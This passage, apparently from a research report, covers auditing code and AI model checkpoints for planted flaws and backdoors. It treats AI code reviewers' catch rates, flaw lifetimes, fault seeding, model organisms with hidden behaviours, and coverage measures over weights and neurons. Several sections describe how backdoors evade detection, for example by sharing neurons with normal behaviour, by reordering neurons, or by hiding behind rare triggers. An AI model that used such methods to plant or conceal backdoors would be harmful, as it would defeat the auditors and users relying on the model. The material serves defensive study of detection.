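According to the university, its researchers sent all their patches before the experiment in good faith, mostly to fix bugs they had found. Even so, maintainers had accepted 64 commits that contained a mistake, about 15% of the total (second and third rows). Other developers had already dealt with 25 of them. The other 39 were found only because the maintainers had a reason to look again.

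These 64 commits are a reason to doubt that one review settles whether a line is sound. The same community examined the same changes twice, expecting trouble the second time, and came to a different conclusion about dozens of them. The commits weren't necessarily security problems, and they don't provide a detection probability, because nobody counted the flawed patches that maintainers had rejected the first time.

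### AI reviewers

The largest test with planted flaws used AI reviewers. In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI systems plant security flaws, all of them memory-handling errors, in changes to 14 C and C++ software libraries, including XZ Utils. The final set contained 1,088 flaws, each shown to work by an input that crashed the altered program but not the original.

Three AI agents then reviewed every change: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. They could read the whole repository, run the code and edit it. The researchers told them to reject and repair any change with an exploitable memory flaw, but also told them that most changes were safe. After each review, the researchers ran the hidden input on the code the reviewer left. The reviewer had caught the flaw if the program still built and no longer crashed, unless the reviewer had undone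 the whole change.

The agents caught 85% to 91% of the flaws. They did much better with single commits than with long histories, where they had to review 50 to 199 commits at once. The single-commit figures below combine two kinds of task.

| Reviewer | Caught overall | Missed in single commits | Missed in long histories | Share of long-history misses in which the reviewer displayed no planted line |
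|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | about 8% | 24% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | about 7% | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 91% | about 3% | 19% | 36% |

Single commits and long histories contained different flaws, which may explain some of the gap. To control for this, Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 5 the same 143 long-history flaws in two forms. It caught 80% when given the full history and 90% when given only the altered commits and those that depended on them. The surrounding harmless changes alone made the flaws harder to find. The same problem could affect a delta audit that covers many small updates together.

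For the last column, the researchers used records of each agent's actions and counted a planted line as seen if the agent had opened or printed it. In long histories, the agent had displayed at least one planted line in every successful review with a usable record. Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol, however, had displayed none in more than a third of their misses, even though all the commits had formally gone through review.

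Sonnet 5 missed 24% of the flaws in long histories, and in 38% of those misses it had displayed no planted line, so it never reached the flaw in about 9% of all cases. In the other 91% it displayed at least one planted line, and it caught the flaw in about 83% of those. By the same calculation, Opus 4.8 displayed a planted line in 98% of cases and caught the flaw in 84% of those. For GPT-6-Sol, the figures are 93% and 87%. These rough estimates assume that the reviews with usable records were typical, and they ignore the few reviews that ended in some other way, such as with a program that no longer built.

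In the earlier formula, the first number in each pair is the reviewer's actual coverage and the second is its detection probability. Opus 4.8 looked at the planted code more often than the other two, but it wasn't noticeably better at recognising the flaw once it had. If all three had looked at every planted line and recognised flaws at their actual rates, they would still have missed roughly one in seven.

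Agents also seemed to catch more flaws when they tested the code after reading it. In one group of single commits, Opus 4.8 caught about 94% of the flaws when it ran some code and about 70% when it only read. Sonnet 5 wrote no test input of its own in 60% of its misses, compared with 27% of its successful reviews. These are only associations, since an agent that already suspects a particular line is more likely to test it.

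Running the project's existing tests did not help. All three agents ran them more often in reviews that failed than in reviews that succeeded. In one case, Sonnet 5 ran all 22 of a project's tests and about 800,000 rounds of fuzzing, which feeds a program automatically generated inputs. Nothing failed, and it approved the change without ever opening the altered commits. The other two agents caught the flaw.

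A second reviewer would often have helped here, unlike in Chromium OS. GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the flaws that Sonnet 5 missed, and only 28 of the 1,088 got past all three agents. If the agents had missed flaws independently, about four would have escaped all three, based on the miss rates for single commits and long histories. The higher number suggests that some flaws are hard for every reviewer, so an auditor can't multiply the miss rates together to estimate how many flaws will escape.

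The agents also failed in different ways. When the two Claude models missed a flaw, they usually approved the change. GPT-6-Sol rejected the change in 79% of its misses, but it repaired the wrong code and left the flaw in place. A project that throws away every rejected change would have been safe in those cases. However, Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often the agents reject harmless changes. A reviewer that rejected everything would let no flaw through, so a project can't judge from a catch rate of 91% alone whether throwing away every rejected change is practical.

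Machines can examine code far more often than people can, but they can still miss flaws in the code they examine. Automated tests ran one line of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, five million times without revealing the bug on it. A tool that tracks which lines the tests have run would have marked that line as covered after the first run. A test can expose a bug only if it runs the faulty line with data that makes the line go wrong.

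## How long does a flaw that review missed survive across releases?

Delta audits give reviewers one main chance to catch a flaw, when the change containing it comes up for review. Once reviewers approve the change, the flaw becomes part of the trusted base, and no reviewer will see the flawed lines again unless somebody edits them or nearby lines.

A flaw that review missed can survive for a long time. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, through fifteen releases from 1998 to 2005. At least 61% of the lines in the last release hadn't changed since the first. A team that trusted the first release and reviewed every later change would never have read most of the code in the last one. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in those years, 87 (62%) were already in the first release.

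Developers may miss a flaw even when they edit the code around it. Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, studied 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 GitHub projects. Half of the vulnerabilities lasted at least 511 days and through nine changes.

### A survival formula

A simple model shows how these chances combine. Let c be the code review coverage, p the detection probability, and h the chance, in each later release, that someone finds or removes a flaw that is already inside. A flaw gets past the first review with probability 1 − cp, and then survives each further release with probability 1 − h. The chance that it is still present after n further releases is therefore

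(1 − cp)(1 − h)ⁿ.

Suppose the calendar package has a new release every quarter, with coverage of 90% and a detection probability of 70%. These values are only illustrative, since detection varies so much with the type of flaw. The chance that a flaw gets in is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%. Suppose also that flaws that get in last four years, or 16 releases, on average. When h is constant, that average is 1/h, so h is 1/16, or 6.25%. After two years, or eight releases, the chance that the flaw is still there is 0.37 × 0.9375⁸, or about 22%. After four years it is 13%, and after ten years 3%.

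The 22% applies to a flaw that someone has submitted. The chance that the package contains a flaw also depends on how often people submit them. If someone submits one with each release, on average 0.37 of a flaw gets in each time, while 6.25% of those already in the package disappear. The two balance when the package holds about six flaws (0.37 / 0.0625). On these figures, reviewing the last tenth of changes (raising coverage from 90% to 100%) would lower that number to about five, while searching old code twice as effectively (doubling h) would lower it to three.

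The formula treats each flaw as coming from one change, but flaws often come from several. Iannone and colleagues found that, on average, at least four commits contributed to a vulnerability. The FFmpeg bug that survived five million automated tests began as a harmless mistake in 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. Reviewers in 2003 had no vulnerability to find, and reviewers in 2010 would have had to notice how the new code interacted with a seven-year-old line.

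For an AI model, h is harder to guess, because later fine-tuning can also alter the weights that carry a backdoor.

### Measured lifetimes

The four-year average comes from Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* They linked 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects to the commits that fixed them, and obtained lifetimes for 5,436. A lifetime runs from the commit that introduced the vulnerability to the commit that fixed it.

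It is usually harder to find out when a vulnerability was introduced than when it was fixed. Other people had already traced the introduction dates of 1,171 vulnerabilities by hand. For the rest, the researchers looked at the lines each fix had changed, used Git to find when developers had last edited those lines or their neighbours, and took a weighted average of the dates. When they tested this method on the hand-traced cases, it overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, so only the averages are reliable.

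The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years, but it varied widely between projects. The last two columns below give the survival formula's results for the paper's means, again assuming quarterly releases and a 37% chance that a flaw gets in.

| Project | Mean lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) | Implied h per quarter | Chance that a submitted flaw is present after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
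| Chromium (web browser) | 2.1 | 1.6 | 12% | 13% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 3.7 | 3.0 | 7% | 21% |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 | 5% | 24% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 7.1 | 6.9 | 4% | 28% |
| Tcpdump (network analysis) | 8.7 | 8.9 | 3% | 29% |
| All 11 projects | 4.1 | 3.0 | 6% | 22% |

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that vulnerability lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution. In such a distribution h is constant, so the chance that someone finds a flaw next month is the same whether it has been there for a week or ten years. The distribution fits the data as a whole well, with a predicted median lifetime of 1,041 days and an actual median of 1,078. One in ten vulnerabilities lasted more than 3,520 days, or nearly ten years.

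The exponential fit looks worse for OpenSSL and Tcpdump. In an exponential distribution, the median is about 69% of the mean, but in these two projects the median and mean are nearly equal. Fewer of their flaws disappeared early than the formula predicts, so the chance that a flaw is still there after two years is probably higher than the table shows.

Ozment and Schechter couldn't fit an exponential to their OpenBSD data. Reports of vulnerabilities from the first release fell by about half from the first half of their study to the second. The easy ones may have been running out, but the researchers had no record of how hard people were looking. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* They also found that the system had become less vulnerable, but not that newer developers necessarily wrote more secure code.

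### Flaws that nobody has found

All these lifetimes come from flaws that somebody eventually found. A flaw that nobody has noticed has no fix, so it isn't in the data, and if many such flaws exist, the true average lifetime must be longer than the measured one. The effect is small at first and grows with time. Suppose a fifth of the flaws that get past review are so well hidden that they are never found, while the rest have an h of 6.25%. The chance that a submitted flaw is still present after two years is then 25% instead of 22%, and after ten years it is 10% instead of 3%.

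Nobody knows how large that hidden group is. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models on the dates of the OpenBSD reports and found only one that fitted acceptably. They used it to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the first release's vulnerabilities in seven and a half years, which would leave almost a third undiscovered. That estimate is shaky. *Estimating the number of distinct faults in a program* (2018), a post on the blog Shape of Code, argues that the dates on which people first find each fault don't contain enough information to choose between the possible models.

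A planted flaw may well have a lower h than an accidental one. Accidental flaws often make a program crash or give a wrong answer, so users report them and automated tests find many of them. Users and tests are unlikely to hit a backdoor's secret trigger by chance. If the attacker is also a maintainer, as in the xz case, they can discourage others from changing the code around the backdoor.

However, Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Picking a type that reviewers tend to miss may therefore not help a planted flaw last much longer once it is in the code, although the data probably include few planted flaws, if any. The xz backdoor lasted less than three months, but it might have lasted longer if it hadn't slowed down logins.

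### A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD

A constant h is also misleading when reviewers suddenly improve. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* how an Anthropic AI model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD.

In 1998, OpenBSD's developers added a feature that lets one computer report to another exactly which pieces of a transmission have arrived. The code keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but didn't check the start, which was harmless in itself. The same code could also delete the only item on the list and then try to attach a new item to the deleted one. This normally couldn't happen, because a number had to pass two seemingly contradictory tests. The missing check made it possible, and an attacker could use it to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over the network.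 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that OpenBSD has since fixed the bug.

The search was in effect a full audit. The researchers gave each copy of the model the source code and a different file to focus on, starting with the files most likely to contain vulnerabilities. The model read the code, ran the program to check for suspected bugs, and reported its findings. About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

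With an h of 6.25% per quarter, only about one flaw in 1,000 would last 27 years. Many of the other flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old. These flaws were probably much harder for earlier reviewers to find than the average suggests. The OpenBSD bug was in the system for most or all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, but their counts don't include it.

In the formula, a full audit that finds a given flaw with probability q multiplies the flaw's chance of survival by 1 − q. An audit with a q of 50% would cut the 22% in the calendar example to 11%. A better reviewer who reads only new changes would not lower that figure, because they never see the old code. This is a strong reason to repeat full audits, particularly after reviewers or their tools improve. Repeating an audit with the same reviewer will usually achieve less, because whatever made them miss a flaw the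 first time may make them miss it again.

A single full audit can also miss many flaws. OpenBSD's developers made an extensive security audit shortly before the first release in Ozment and Schechter's study, yet that release still contained at least 87 vulnerabilities. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected modern fuzzing tools, which came into wide use around 2016, to first uncover a batch of very old flaws and then shorten flaw lifetimes, but they saw neither effect in Linux. New fuzzing methods kept finding old flaws in already-fuzzed code, including two in Linux's USB drivers that had been there for more than 13 years.

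Full audits are expensive, and new code deserves attention first. In the four projects where Alexopoulos and colleagues compared code ages, vulnerable code was younger on average than the rest of the code.

A flaw can also survive after it has been found. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Sometimes maintainers patch a flaw quickly, but the public learns of it much later. In *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues examined 94 vulnerabilities chosen because their history had begun at least a year before publication. The median time was 9 days to a patch and 619 days to public disclosure. Until disclosure, users who install only the updates marked as security fixes could easily have kept the flawed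 version.

### Fault seeding

Since nobody can count undiscovered flaws directly, engineers sometimes estimate the number by planting some of their own. This is fault seeding. Someone plants s known flaws in a program, and reviewers or testers who don't know where they are search for flaws. They find k of the planted ones and n others. If planted and real flaws are equally easy to find, the searchers have found the same share of each:

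k / s = n / N,

where N is the total number of real flaws. Therefore N = n × s / k.

In an example from *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of teaching notes, engineers plant 100 flaws, and testers find 73 of them along with 219 real ones. The estimated total is 219 × 100 / 73, or 300 real flaws, so an estimated 81 remain. The 27 planted flaws that the testers missed are also still in the program, and the engineers must remember to remove them.

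The method comes from counting animals. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) describes a lake with two kinds of fish, chub and trout. If biologists tag 1,000 chub and release them, and fishermen later catch 50 tagged and 300 untagged chub, the lake has about 6,000 untagged chub. The biologists can use the tagged chub to estimate the number of trout only if both kinds are equally easy to catch. Similarly, reviewers can use planted flaws to estimate the number of real ones only if both are equally hard to find.

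Misjudging how easy real flaws are to find compared with planted ones can greatly change the estimate of how many remain. In the example, testers found 73% of the planted flaws. If real flaws were only half as easy to find, the testers would have found 36.5% of them, so the program would have had 600 real flaws, with 381 remaining instead of 81.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. With a little help, one common fuzzer found about three-quarters of the planted bugs in one group of tests. Some of the programs also contained real, previously reported bugs, at least 50 in all, and the fuzzers found none of them.

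Part of the difference came from the test itself. Most of the real bugs would have gone unnoticed without an extra tool for detecting memory errors, and 17 of them needed program options that the researchers hadn't turned on. But the bugs' locations mattered too. In the three programs the researchers examined most closely, about 85% of the planted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. The planting tool had put them there because it required locations that some input was known to reach. Two real bugs in one of these programs were at least two functions further away.

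Planted flaws can be hard to find. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an experiment with 17 programs written by different people for the same task. The researchers made 408 versions, each with one planted error, and measured how long each version ran before failing. Some planted errors were very hard to find, as were some of the original ones. But errors of the same type varied in how hard they were to find, and occasionally a planted error corrected an original one.

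### Test backdoors

Researchers who study hidden behaviour in AI models use a similar method. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then measure how often an auditor discovers it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the animals biologists use in experiments. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, compares auditing tools on a collection of model organisms with different hidden behaviours and training methods.

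One difficulty is confirming that the planted behaviour is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and much more often than an ordinary model did. Seven of the 13 passed. If an auditor examined all 13 and found the behaviour in 6 of those 7 and in none of the others, the success rate would be 46% across all 13 models, or 86% across the 7 that passed.

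Training can also leave clues that a real attacker might avoid. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which covers models trained to accept false facts, warns that auditors may be able to expose such a fact by asking a model about its surprising beliefs, because the training documents unusually often described the false facts as surprising. An auditor who succeeds this way may be no better at catching a careful attacker.

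Test models can also make a detection tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which planted the same few habits by several training methods. They looked for the habits with a logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. It worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and could still chat well (0.61). Careless training had apparently damaged some of the others in ways that made their habits harder to find, so a tool that failed on them might do better on a realistic model. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a test model keeps its general abilities and that its answers and internal activity still resemble those of the original.

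Even with realistic test models, the seeding formula is of little use when the auditor finds no real backdoors. Suppose an auditor finds the backdoor in 45 of 50 test models, then examines a supplier's model and finds nothing. Because n is zero, the formula gives zero real backdoors, whatever the other numbers are. But if the supplier's model had a backdoor as easy to find as the planted ones, the auditor would still miss it one time in ten. If the attacker had hidden it better than the researchers hid theirs, the chance of missing it would be higher, and the auditor couldn't tell from the test models how much higher.

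## What could count as an examined part of a model?

In the survival formula, c stands for coverage, the share of the changes that a reviewer has examined. In software, the obvious unit is the line of code, which someone has either reviewed or not. An auditor has to decide what to count before they can give c a value for a new checkpoint.

Weights are easier to audit than code in one respect. Subtracting one checkpoint from the next gives a complete list of the changes, and none of them can bring in another package, as the malicious axios releases did. But a delta audit also assumes that reviewers can examine each change separately, and a weight delta doesn't divide into parts they can examine that way.

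### Why the weight delta has no natural parts

The most obvious difficulty is the number of changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which favours better answers over worse ones, left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split, with 2% to 22% unchanged in all but one of the supervised models, which had 60%, and 47% to 86% unchanged after reinforcement learning.

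Reinforcement learning still leaves a great deal to examine. In a model with seven billion weights, about 2.2 billion change if 68.5% stay the same, and 280 million change even if 96% do. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes in nearly every matrix. These changes were almost always of nearly full rank, so an auditor couldn't summarise them with a few patterns, as they could for a LoRA.

The changes also multiply one another. Suppose a signal passes through two weights in a row, 2 and then 3, so that it comes out six times as large. A fine-tune raises both weights by 1, and the signal now comes out 3 × 4 = 12 times as large. Raising only the first weight would have given 9, and raising only the second would have given 8. Separately the two changes add 3 and 2, but together they add 6. In general,

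(w₁ + δ₁)(w₂ + δ₂) = w₁w₂ + δ₁w₂ + w₁δ₂ + δ₁δ₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the old weights and δ₁ and δ₂ the changes. The last term belongs to neither change alone. The two middle terms depend on the old weights, so an auditor who looks only at the delta can't work out what it does. A language model has many layers, each with its own matrices, so it has vastly more of these combined terms.

One behaviour can also be spread across many weights. Khilar's method looks for the trigger in certain matrices near the start of the model. Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their base values, which should have disabled the backdoor if those weights were responsible for it, but the attack success rate was still 0.97. The scan covered only some of the matrices in every second layer of that region, so the reset left many neighbouring changes in place. When Khilar reset layers cumulatively from the first,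 the behaviour disappeared after 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models. No group of four consecutive layers was necessary for the behaviour.

This redundancy would mislead an auditor who undid the changes four layers at a time to see which ones mattered. The backdoor would still work after each test, so no group of layers would seem to matter. The auditor would also need to know the trigger to run the test. In XZ Utils, by contrast, the hidden files were harmless without one line in a build script. Weights can also look suspicious when the backdoor no longer works. In one of Khilar's models, the method still found the trigger in the weights after further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor.

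The same weights can also contribute to several behaviours. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network in which 64 separate small computations share layers only 21 neurons wide. A neuron combines many inputs, each multiplied by a weight, into a single number. The researchers write that a network's weights "do not have an obvious decomposition into parts". Neurons and whole layers are the natural candidates for parts, but they often don't correspond to any one computation that a person could describe.

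Finally, weights can change without any change in behaviour. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the formula for reordering the neurons in a layer:

Σⱼ a_π(j) σ(w_π(j) · x + b_π(j)) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ).

Here x is the input, wⱼ and bⱼ are the numbers that neuron j applies to it, σ is a fixed function, aⱼ holds the weights that pass the result on, and π is any reordering of the neurons. Both sides add up the same terms in a different order. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) illustrates this by swapping two neurons, which gives a different set of weights but the same function. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 3,072 such neurons in each layer, so the number of possible orders for one layer has more than 9,000 digits.

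Reordering a model's neurons can create a large difference in weights between checkpoints without changing how the model works. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this hid a backdoor from methods that compare weights, but not from methods that compare the models' internal activity or outputs. Moving functions around in a file can also produce a long diff, but a code reviewer can usually see that nothing else changed. An auditor could try to match each neuron with its old counterpart before subtracting the weights, though the match may be less certain if fine-tuning has also changed the neurons.

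### Weights scanned

The simplest unit is the individual weight. Coverage is then the fraction of changed weights that a program has read. A program can easily read them all, so a useless audit can reach 100% coverage just as a good one can. In the survival formula, c is 1 and the result depends entirely on p, the detection probability.

Scanning more weights can make a backdoor harder to find. In one of Khilar's models, the attacker had put the backdoor in deeper layers. A scan of layers 14, 16 and 18 ranked part of the trigger first, but a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it, because layers with no useful information gave other tokens higher scores. Similarly, the AI reviewers in *CyberDual* had more trouble finding planted flaws when harmless commits surrounded them.

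### Neurons activated by tests

Software testers have long measured which lines of a program run during their tests. This is test coverage, and it differs from code review coverage because nobody has to read the lines. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, pointed out that it is of little use for neural networks, in which every input runs through the same code. In most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead:

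neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test / all neurons.

To explain why tracking inactive neurons might help, Pei and colleagues described a program with a bug that appears only when the input is the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. Random tests would almost never include that number, but a tester could see that the lines of code it triggers had never run. They hoped to find untested behaviour in neural networks the same way, by looking for neurons that had stayed inactive.

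Their tool altered images and other inputs both to activate more neurons and to make models trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors. For example, one self-driving system steered correctly on a picture of a road but would have hit the guardrail on a slightly darker version. The comparison between models may explain much of this success, since the researchers warned that high neuron coverage alone might not reveal many errors.

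Later researchers tested whether higher neuron coverage goes with finding more faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the limited correlation stated in its title. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes an experiment with 200 sets of 1,000 images, each with a different share of images altered to fool the model. A stricter coverage measure, based on how neurons in neighbouring layers affect each other, had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of altered images, so coverage tended to be lower in the sets that revealed more errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also concludes that coverage is a poor indicator of fault detection. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality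 of Deep Neural Networks*, cite an earlier finding that testers found more defects by calculating which changes to an input would most affect the output than by trying to increase coverage.

Those studies were about ordinary errors, but Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested coverage measures on a backdoor in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*. They trained a small model to recognise handwritten digits and put a white square in the corner of 600 of its 60,000 training images, so that it would read any digit with the square as a 7. They then made test sets of 1,000 images, with the square in 0% to 10% of each set, and measured 14 versions of coverage. No version of basic neuron coverage distinguished the sets, and neither did the measures based on neighbouring layers.

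Five finer measures did rise with the number of triggered images. One counts neurons whose output goes above or below the range seen in training. In sets without triggered images, no single limit of these ranges was crossed by more than about one image, but with 100 triggered images, at least one limit was crossed by about 65. However, the researchers already knew the trigger and added it to the images themselves. Their result suggests that these measures can detect a trigger that is already in the tests, but not that an auditor would find the trigger by trying to raise the measures.

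Neurons that stay inactive in ordinary tests can still be a useful warning. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found that triggers in early backdoors activated neurons that clean inputs left dormant. They removed the least active neurons until accuracy on clean inputs fell by more than 4%, which is similar to deleting code that no test reaches. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% for a speech recogniser, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign detector. But they then designed an attack to evade this defence by making the backdoor and the normal behaviour use the same neurons. Removing inactive neurons no longer stopped the backdoor, and a tester could have activated every neuron it used without seeing the payload.

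*TrojanZoo* (2020) gives some support to the original idea, reporting that triggers in image models tend to activate neurons that clean inputs seldom use, although fine-tuning greatly reduces the difference. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) follows paths of neurons to construct possible triggers, and it found backdoors in image models even when the trigger covered half the picture. The method uses neurons to guide its search for suspicious inputs and doesn't treat the share of neurons activated as evidence that the model is safe.

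For language models, the largest study is *Antidote or Placebo?* by Ren, Song and colleagues (2026). They ran 5,000 ordinary texts through each model, then added altered copies that made it give a wrong answer. The table shows basic neuron coverage before and after they added the copies made with one of the attack methods.

| Activation threshold | Llama-2 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.6% → 96.8% | 100% → 100% | 99.1% → 99.2% |
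| 0.50 | 60.3% → 61.6% | 99.9% → 99.9% | 97.0% → 97.6% |
| 0.75 | 37.1% → 41.7% | 83.0% → 85.7% | 70.1% → 73.2% |

At the lowest threshold, ordinary texts had already activated almost every neuron, so coverage could barely rise. At higher thresholds it did rise, but any new text can activate a few more neurons. Ren and colleagues therefore compared harmful misspellings, which changed the model's answer, with similar harmless ones, which didn't. Across all their measures, the harmful misspellings added only about 0.3% more coverage. The gap was larger in a few cases, such as models of Llama-2's type at a threshold of 0.75, where harmful misspellings added 4.1 percentage points and harmless ones added 1.9.

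Coverage was better at measuring how varied a set of tests was. It rose with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 comparisons and with the balance between categories in 30. But a varied set of tests can still omit the trigger. The researchers also averaged each neuron's activity over the whole text, which could dilute the effect of a short trigger in a long prompt, though they didn't test this.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RACC* that most neurons in a language model have nothing to do with safety, so counting all of them adds noise. They instead record the model's internal activity on a sample of harmful prompts, find the main directions in which that activity varies, and measure how strongly a new prompt activates each direction. A test set's coverage depends on which directions, and which combinations of them, it activates. Coverage increased with effective jailbreaks (prompts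 that get a model to ignore its safety rules) but was insensitive to repetitive or harmless prompts.

That makes it a better measure for jailbreak tests but probably a poor one for backdoors. The directions come from known harmful prompts, but a prompt that triggers a backdoor can look harmless, such as a question about the capital of Peru that starts with "Quartz ledger:". The measure is designed to give harmless prompts no credit.

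### Inputs tried

An auditor could instead count inputs, dividing the number tried by the number possible. With SmolLM2-360M's 49,152 tokens, the number of possible three-token triggers is

49,152³ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴, or about 120 trillion.

A million prompts, each trying a different three-token string, would cover about one in 120 million of the possible strings. Trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 3,800 years. "Quartz ledger:" is one token longer, which multiplies the work by 49,152, the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Even a tester who guessed the trigger might not notice the backdoor. If they typed the trigger and asked for the capital of Peru without suggesting a wrong answer, the model would have nothing to agree with.

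This count is too pessimistic in some ways. If the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, a text of 1,000 tokens tests 998 three-token sequences, and a million such texts could cover about one in 120,000 of the possible sequences. An attacker may also prefer readable words. If the auditor knows that the trigger is two words from a particular list of 10,000, there are only 100 million possibilities, and a million prompts would cover 1% of them. Ordinary tests may also set off a broad trigger by accident. For example, some of the backdoors built by Petrowitsch and colleagues respond to the topic of the prompt rather than a particular phrase. Trying more inputs therefore raises the chance of finding a backdoor, but the increase is negligible if the trigger is a rare phrase.

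Statistics can support a stronger claim than these tiny fractions suggest, but only about ordinary use. Suppose an auditor draws n prompts at random from the requests that users normally send, and the model behaves well on all of them. If the true share of bad responses were r, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

r ≈ 3 / n.

After a million clean results, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about three in a million ordinary requests. This holds for a model of any size and requires no knowledge of its weights.

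Suppose the model has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one ordinary request in a trillion. The model easily meets the bound on ordinary requests, and would still meet it after ten million tests. But the person who planted the backdoor can include the trigger in every request, and close to 100% of the responses to those requests will be bad.

The bound is often good enough for accidental bugs. A bug that appears once in a trillion uses rarely harms anyone, so its rarity in tests is a fair guide to its importance. That doesn't hold for a backdoor, because the attacker can choose the input that triggers it. Liu and colleagues assume that a user will accept a model only if it is accurate enough on the user's own test data, so their attacker has to preserve that accuracy. Their backdoored face recogniser identified 97.8% of ordinary pictures correctly, and its backdoor worked on every picture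 with the trigger, a particular pair of sunglasses.

### Components explained

Counting weights, neurons or inputs doesn't require anyone to understand the model. A measure closer to code review would be the share of the model's internal workings that somebody has explained. To measure that share, researchers have to find parts that can be explained.

Bushnaq and colleagues split each matrix W into many simple pieces that approximately add up to it:

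W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each piece is the product of two lists of numbers, u and v. As *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains, v determines what information the piece reads from its input, and u determines what it writes to the next stage. A matrix can be split into such pieces in endless ways, so researchers train the pieces to meet further conditions. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the pieces should add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed on any one input. Bushnaq and colleagues also require that switching off the unneeded pieces, in any combination, leaves the output about the same. Training includes a repeated search for combinations that break this rule.

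The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, allowing for up to 38,912 pieces. Only about 10,000 were ever noticeably needed, with an average of 205 needed at each position in a text. Many responded to recognisable kinds of text, and the researchers could edit some by hand to change how the model predicted emotions. This is some evidence that weights can be divided into meaningful parts, even if those parts aren't individual weights.

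The parts don't yet account for the whole model. When the researchers used all the parts, without the small remainder that the parts don't capture, the model performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training. When they switched off parts that the method considered unneeded, the figure fell to between 8% and 27%, depending on how they chose to switch them off. A short search for a damaging combination of unneeded parts found one that changed the output moderately, and a search eight times as long found one that changed it drastically. An earlier method, which replaced one layer of GPT-4 with 16 million interpretable features, scored 10% on the same scale.

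The method uses ordinary text to determine which pieces are needed. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in that text, the weights behind the backdoor may end up in pieces that look unneeded, or in the remainder. An auditor could then explain all 10,000 active pieces without examining the backdoor. This is an inference from how the method works, but the same thing happened with dormant neurons. It would make sense to examine the apparently unused pieces too, though there are no ordinary examples to help explain them.

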